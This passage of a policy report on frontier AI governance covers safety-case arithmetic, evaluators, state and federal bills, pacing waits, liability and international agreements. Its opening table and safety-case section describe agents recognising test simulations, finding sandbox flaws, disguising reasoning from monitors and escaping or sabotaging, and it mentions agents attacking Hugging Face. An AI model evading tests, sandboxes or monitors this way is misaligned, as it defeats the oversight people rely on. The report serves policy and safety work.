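| The agent attempts something harmful in at most 1 task in 10,000 | Simulated tasks that tempt it to cheat | The agent recognizes the simulations |
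| The sandbox blocks 90% of attempts | Experts spend weeks trying to break out | The agent finds a flaw they missed |
| Monitors stop 95% of the remaining attempts in time | Staff stage harmful actions and count the alerts | The agent disguises its reasoning |

The company should expect 20 attempts, of which two get past the sandbox. If monitors stop 95% of those, an average of 0.1 attempts succeed, so the chance of serious harm is about 10%. The company might decide this is too high and improve the sandbox before going ahead.

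The calculation assumes that an agent able to escape the sandbox is no better than others at deceiving the monitor. If agents that are good at one tend to be good at the other, monitors might stop only half of the attempts that get out of the sandbox, and on average one attempt would succeed. A safety case states this assumption explicitly, so outsiders can challenge it. For example, the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring are the kind of evidence that should make a company lower the 95% figure.

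According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now uses safety cases alongside its reviews before staff use and before release. The case for staff use has to deal mainly with sabotage and escape, because staff may give a model access to the company's code and computers. The case for release also has to cover criminals who try to misuse the model. If only people at OpenAI read these documents, the documents will improve the company's decisions but won't let outsiders judge those decisions.

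Cotra thinks it is too early to rely on outsiders to verify safety cases, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. She would rather evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Companies could then copy one another's methods, scientists elsewhere could join the discussion, and the public could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. METR's November report, published six weeks after she wrote this, contains redactions that show evaluators are still far from that standard.

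Evaluators also need comparable methods. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and reproducing a test may require a model's weights. She added that testing a model by itself can miss what it does with the software around it. But giving more people access to weights creates more targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, one involving a stolen key for using public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

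### What would make the checks stronger

Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators. Most of the weaknesses in the present arrangements come from the company's control over them, and four changes would reduce it:

- Legal access. A law could give evaluators a right to the records, staff and models they need, as Amodei and some members of Congress have proposed. A company could then neither expel them nor narrow their scope to avoid a bad result.
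- Secure funding. Developers could pay a compulsory fee into a fund that a public body distributes. American bank regulators already get much of their money from the banks they supervise, but a bank can't cut its payment because it dislikes a finding.
- Protected publication. Someone other than the company would decide which information is too sensitive to publish, and any delay would have a fixed limit. Evaluators would also need protection from lawsuits and retaliation.
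- A regulator who can act. An evaluator might discover that a company's monitoring does not work, but only someone with legal authority could make the company stop using the model until it does.

Legal authority helps only if officials use it. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI regulator would have the same problem and less time to act, so a law could set a deadline for a company to correct a serious fault or stop using the model.

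## Proposals to slow development or regulate it

American state laws mainly require companies to publish plans and report accidents, so they give officials little authority to make a company fix a dangerous fault. The main proposals of 2026 would let officials block a model, limit how fast models improve or make developers pay for more of the damage they cause.

### What the law already requires

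California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act covers similar topics but gives officials more power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus across these laws that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

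| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
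| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

California's largest fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The EU AI Act's maximum for a company of that size would be about $2 billion a year, so it is the only one of these laws with fines large enough to matter to a leading lab.

The state laws also leave out many near misses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the laws' definition of a critical safety incident generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If an agent escapes and staff catch it before anyone gets hurt, the company may not have to tell the state, even though such an escape is the best warning officials could get of a worse one. The laws' effect also depends on how officials apply them, and Ziosi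 (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to influence other governments.

### Testing with the power to block a release

Amodei's June framework would go further than the state laws. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. It would work roughly like this:

1. The developer tests its model for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research.
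2. It publishes a summary of the results, and at least one independent evaluator publishes a review.
3. If the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, the government can block or deter its deployment.
4. A company that breaks the rules pays a penalty based on its worldwide revenue, which rises with each violation.

OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier, with a weaker check on releases. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, to evaluate each frontier model before release. But in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan concludes that such a check constrains developers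 only as far as the evaluator's capacity allows.

Suppose five labs each finish a new model every two months, or 30 a year in total, and one government team needs six weeks to test each one. The team can test eight a year, so the other 22 reach the public untested. Four teams could test all 30.

Lawmakers could require companies to get government approval before releasing a model, which they can now do without it. A staff shortage at the agency would then delay safe models instead of letting dangerous ones through, so companies would have a strong reason to want the agency well staffed. American drug regulation works this way. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and approvals have become faster.

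Khan also thinks the government could test models faster and more independently than private evaluators, since there are only about five frontier labs and a private testing industry would have to start nearly from scratch. In remarks published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, says he prefers a competitive market of verifiers because technology moves faster than any law. Competition could make verifiers quicker and better, but if labs choose their own, it could also reward the most lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks could shop around among credit-rating agencies for the best rating on risky mortgage securities.

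Requiring safety tests only before release would also have missed the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. To cover that danger, companies would have to test models before their own staff use them widely.

The law also has to define how much danger justifies blocking a model. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell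 the Commerce Department.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The weakest part of the test is its requirement that the danger be imminent. If a model could help someone build a virus over the next year, the danger might be very large but not imminent, and officials would have to wait.

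Anthropic said the draft represented its June framework, which also warns against heavy-handed government power. The company has reason to worry about that after its dispute with the Pentagon. But lawmakers can limit abuse without such a narrow test. Under the bipartisan version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, an order to suspend a model would last 45 days at first and 90 days once final. The government would have to prove its case at a fast hearing and lift the order when the danger passed, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute. That bill also required an imminent risk, but it covered development and internal use as well as release. With these protections, Congress could safely let officials act on a serious risk that is further off.

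### A wait between models

Testing rules apply to one model at a time and don't limit how quickly the next one arrives. In November Amodei proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. During the wait, staff and evaluators could check whether the model was likely to sabotage that work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

A fixed wait could slow a company more if it finishes new models more often. If all research stops during the wait, a company that needs 90 days to develop each model would take 150 days with a 60-day wait, so it would spend 40% of the year waiting. The table gives the number of days spent waiting in a year.

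| Time needed to develop each model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 13 | 52 | 72 |
| 180 days | 26 | 91 | 122 |
| 90 days | 49 | 146 | 183 |
| 45 days | 87 | 209 | 243 |

A 60-day wait for each new model would delay a company with one new model a year by less than two months. If progress speeds up until each model takes 45 days, the company would spend more than half of the year waiting. The rule restricts companies more as development accelerates, which is useful when legislators can't predict the pace.

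These figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, spending 60 days with the old one puts the company about five days behind. If it would have doubled the speed of research, the company falls 30 days behind. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI contributes most to its own improvement. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's 14-day trial delays it by between a day and a week per model.

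Fourteen days is also short for a serious test. The METR employee who found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring needed three weeks. Evaluators could start before training ends, but the finished model may behave differently.

The hardest problem for lawmakers is defining "much stronger". They could use the computing power that went into training, which is easy to count but misses improvements that come from better methods. Test scores would capture those improvements, but a company could avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. If a 10% improvement triggered the wait, a company could release four models, each 8% better than the last, and improve by 36% in total without waiting. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, not the one just before it.

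They could also measure how much a model speeds up research, which is closest to what worries Amodei. But Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged widely depending on the method. A workable law would probably start the wait when a model passed either a computing threshold or a set score on tests that a regulator chose and kept secret. This would sometimes delay a harmless model, but a 60-day delay is much easier to reverse than the mistake of failing to delay a dangerous one.

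### Letting companies agree to slow down

Companies could agree to the same wait without Congress, but antitrust law is an obstacle, and a good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that agreed to delay their models would have to explain why their case was different.

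Courts are friendlier to common safety standards, so some kinds of cooperation need less permission than others:

- Sharing information about attacks and incidents has the most support. A bill from July would allow it and let companies coordinate their responses, according to Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Google supports the bill, and the head of a group that shares security warnings among hospitals said in the announcement from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) that removing antitrust barriers would protect patients.
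- Agreeing to run the same tests before release would be riskier, especially if small developers could not afford them.
- Agreeing on when to train or release a model is the riskiest, and it is the kind of cooperation that pacing requires.

This last kind would need an exemption from Congress. A promise from the Justice Department not to sue would not be enough, because private customers can sue too, as four consumers already have. Congress has granted such an exemption before in the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that cooperate in a government-approved plan a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the covid-19 pandemic so that competing suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment.

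Sacks opposes a waiver because he thinks the companies would use it to form a cartel. Rivals that are allowed to discuss release dates can easily avoid competing with one another, which keeps prices higher. Congress could reduce this danger by having officials attend every meeting, forbidding any discussion of prices or customers, and letting the waiver expire after a year unless lawmakers voted to renew it.

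It could also avoid the antitrust problem by setting the wait in law. Each company would then follow a public rule and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals. Someone who objected only to collusion should prefer that solution, but Sacks also called Amodei's legislative proposals regulatory capture. His main disagreement with Amodei is about whether the law should slow development at all, and a better antitrust exemption would not resolve it.

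### Making developers pay for harm

Liability appeals to Karpf partly because it could slow companies down without a legal definition of a strong model. Its supporters disagree about when a developer should have to pay. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as supporting this approach, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

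The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 that strict liability gives people a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, while a negligence rule only gives them a reason to do it carefully. Suppose a lab expects to earn $50 million from releasing a model. It has taken every reasonable precaution, but there is still a 1% chance that the model will do $10 billion of damage to other people, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Under a negligence rule the lab would owe nothing for that damage, so it releases the model. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $50 million overall, so it holds the model back or looks for a better safeguard.

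Negligence is also hard to prove in AI cases. A victim would have to show what reasonable care required, but the industry has no settled standards and the company holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the break-in cost.

The strongest objection is that strict liability makes companies pay for harm they could not have prevented, which could discourage useful products. Strict liability could be especially hard on developers of open-weight models, who can't control how others use their models. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the House of Representatives, partly avoids this problem. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Developers would presumably not be liable under that rule if a criminal deliberately used a model to attack a hospital, but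 they would be if an agent attacked the hospital on its own.

Even strict liability can't deter a company from causing harm it could never pay for, so Amodei and Mowshowitz also want regulation. Congress reached the same conclusion about nuclear power in the 1950s. It required operators to carry insurance and capped their total liability, because insurers would not cover the worst accidents. It also required every plant to have a license.

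### The bills in Congress

Congress has three main proposals for frontier AI, besides Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. The table is based on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

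| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Power to block | Yes, but no binding safety standards | Yes; every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes; models must meet government standards |
| Limits on capability growth | None described | None described | Yes, if CAISI requires them |
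| New liability | None described | None described | For models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest, and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast companies' models grow in capability, or what goes into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft leaves CAISI to choose the limits, so the agency, rather than Congress, would have the difficult task of defining a much stronger model. That is probably better than fixing a number in law, because an agency can change its definition as models change. But companies would lobby the agency and might challenge its decisions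 in court.

The sponsors say their bill would give the government "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it passed. A company that finishes a model every three months would produce six more in that time. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the growth limits could not start before the end of 2028, a year or more after the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers. Congress could shorten the delay by starting with incident reports, which need little preparation, and a simple temporary waiting period between models.

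MONITOR's approval requirement would be the most familiar to companies. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. Companies would lose some flexibility but gain rules that a future president could not change quickly.

The July version of FRONTIER was weaker than it looked. It divided developers into three tiers. A startup training its first frontier model would only have to publish reports and disclose incidents, while about five companies would need continuous outside assessment. Companies would have to report incidents within 72 hours, even if a model's escape had harmed nobody. These provisions respond well to concerns about small companies and to gaps in state law. But *Congress moves at tech pace* found that the bill gave the new regulator no money and no power to demand documents. If a company's report left out something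 important, officials would have had to rely on the company to supply it.

The biggest change between July and December concerns preemption. The Foundation for American Innovation defended the July version, which would have overridden state rules on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures while leaving states other powers. A single set of rules would spare companies the cost of following many conflicting ones. But Khan warned that if Congress removed the state laws before the federal tests existed, neither would protect anyone in the meantime. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered an earlier draft the best federal framework yet but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

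Supporters of narrow preemption disagree about which state laws federal law should replace. Anthropic's June framework would let a strong enough federal law replace state rules on the frontier risks it covered, while leaving states free to protect children and consumers. Mowshowitz sees room for federal rules to replace state ones on subjects such as child safety and faked images, but wants states to stay free to regulate frontier AI. He has the better argument on catastrophic risks for now, because states have working laws and Congress does not. Once a federal regulator is testing models, a state test of the same danger would add less.

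None of the three is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had passed committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that two senators from opposite parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill that week. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. The bills will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

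### Agreements between governments

National laws can't stop a developer abroad. After a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, officials could quickly explain that it was an accident, which could prevent retaliation. But a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds, and it only works if both countries answer calls. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

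The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed that month, is also voluntary. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company that depends on federal contracts or goodwill has good reason to comply, but an administration can drop such a demand as easily as it made it, and the public has no legal right to the audit results.

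On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that they committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Sharing alerts could still be useful because an attack that works on one company's model may work on another's.

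Britain hopes to get wider agreement in 2027, when it leads the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The compact doesn't exist yet, and Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in December. Britain will therefore be asking other countries to accept duties it has not yet imposed on its own companies.

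None of these four steps legally binds a company or government to slow down. The EU's AI Act doesn't require a slowdown either, but it binds American and Chinese companies that sell their models in Europe, so it has more force abroad than any of the agreements.

### The lead over China

The most common objection to all of these measures is that they would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Amodei shares that worry about a full pause, but a limited delay would use up only part of the American lead.

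Suppose American labs lead China by nine months and develop a model every 180 days, and China does not slow down. If research stopped during a 60-day wait for each model, the American labs would lose 91 days a year and their lead would last three years. If they kept working at half speed with older models, they would lose 52 days a year and the lead would last just over five years. A lead of only six months would last at least two years. The labs could therefore keep waiting for a while without losing their lead, but not indefinitely, and several measures together would use up the lead faster.

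Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress, because Chinese developers can train their models on the answers that American models produce. Schiff and Banks's bill would help companies detect and resist this technique, called distillation. If American models improved more slowly, developers who copy them would have less to learn from, so the American lead would shrink more slowly than in the example.

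The United States can also slow China down directly. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips, and Mowshowitz supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, three bills that Amodei has backed for this purpose. The more these restrictions extend the American lead, the more time American companies have to work on safety without falling behind.

These restrictions may make it harder to get China to slow down too, which Amodei also wants. Chinese leaders may reasonably suspect that a country withholding chips from them wants a joint slowdown in order to stay ahead. They would be more likely to agree if they also feared losing control of their own systems, and if each country could check that the other was complying. The United States could test their interest without giving up much. It could offer to use the hotline to share what it learns from incidents, while keeping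 its chip restrictions until it could verify a larger agreement.
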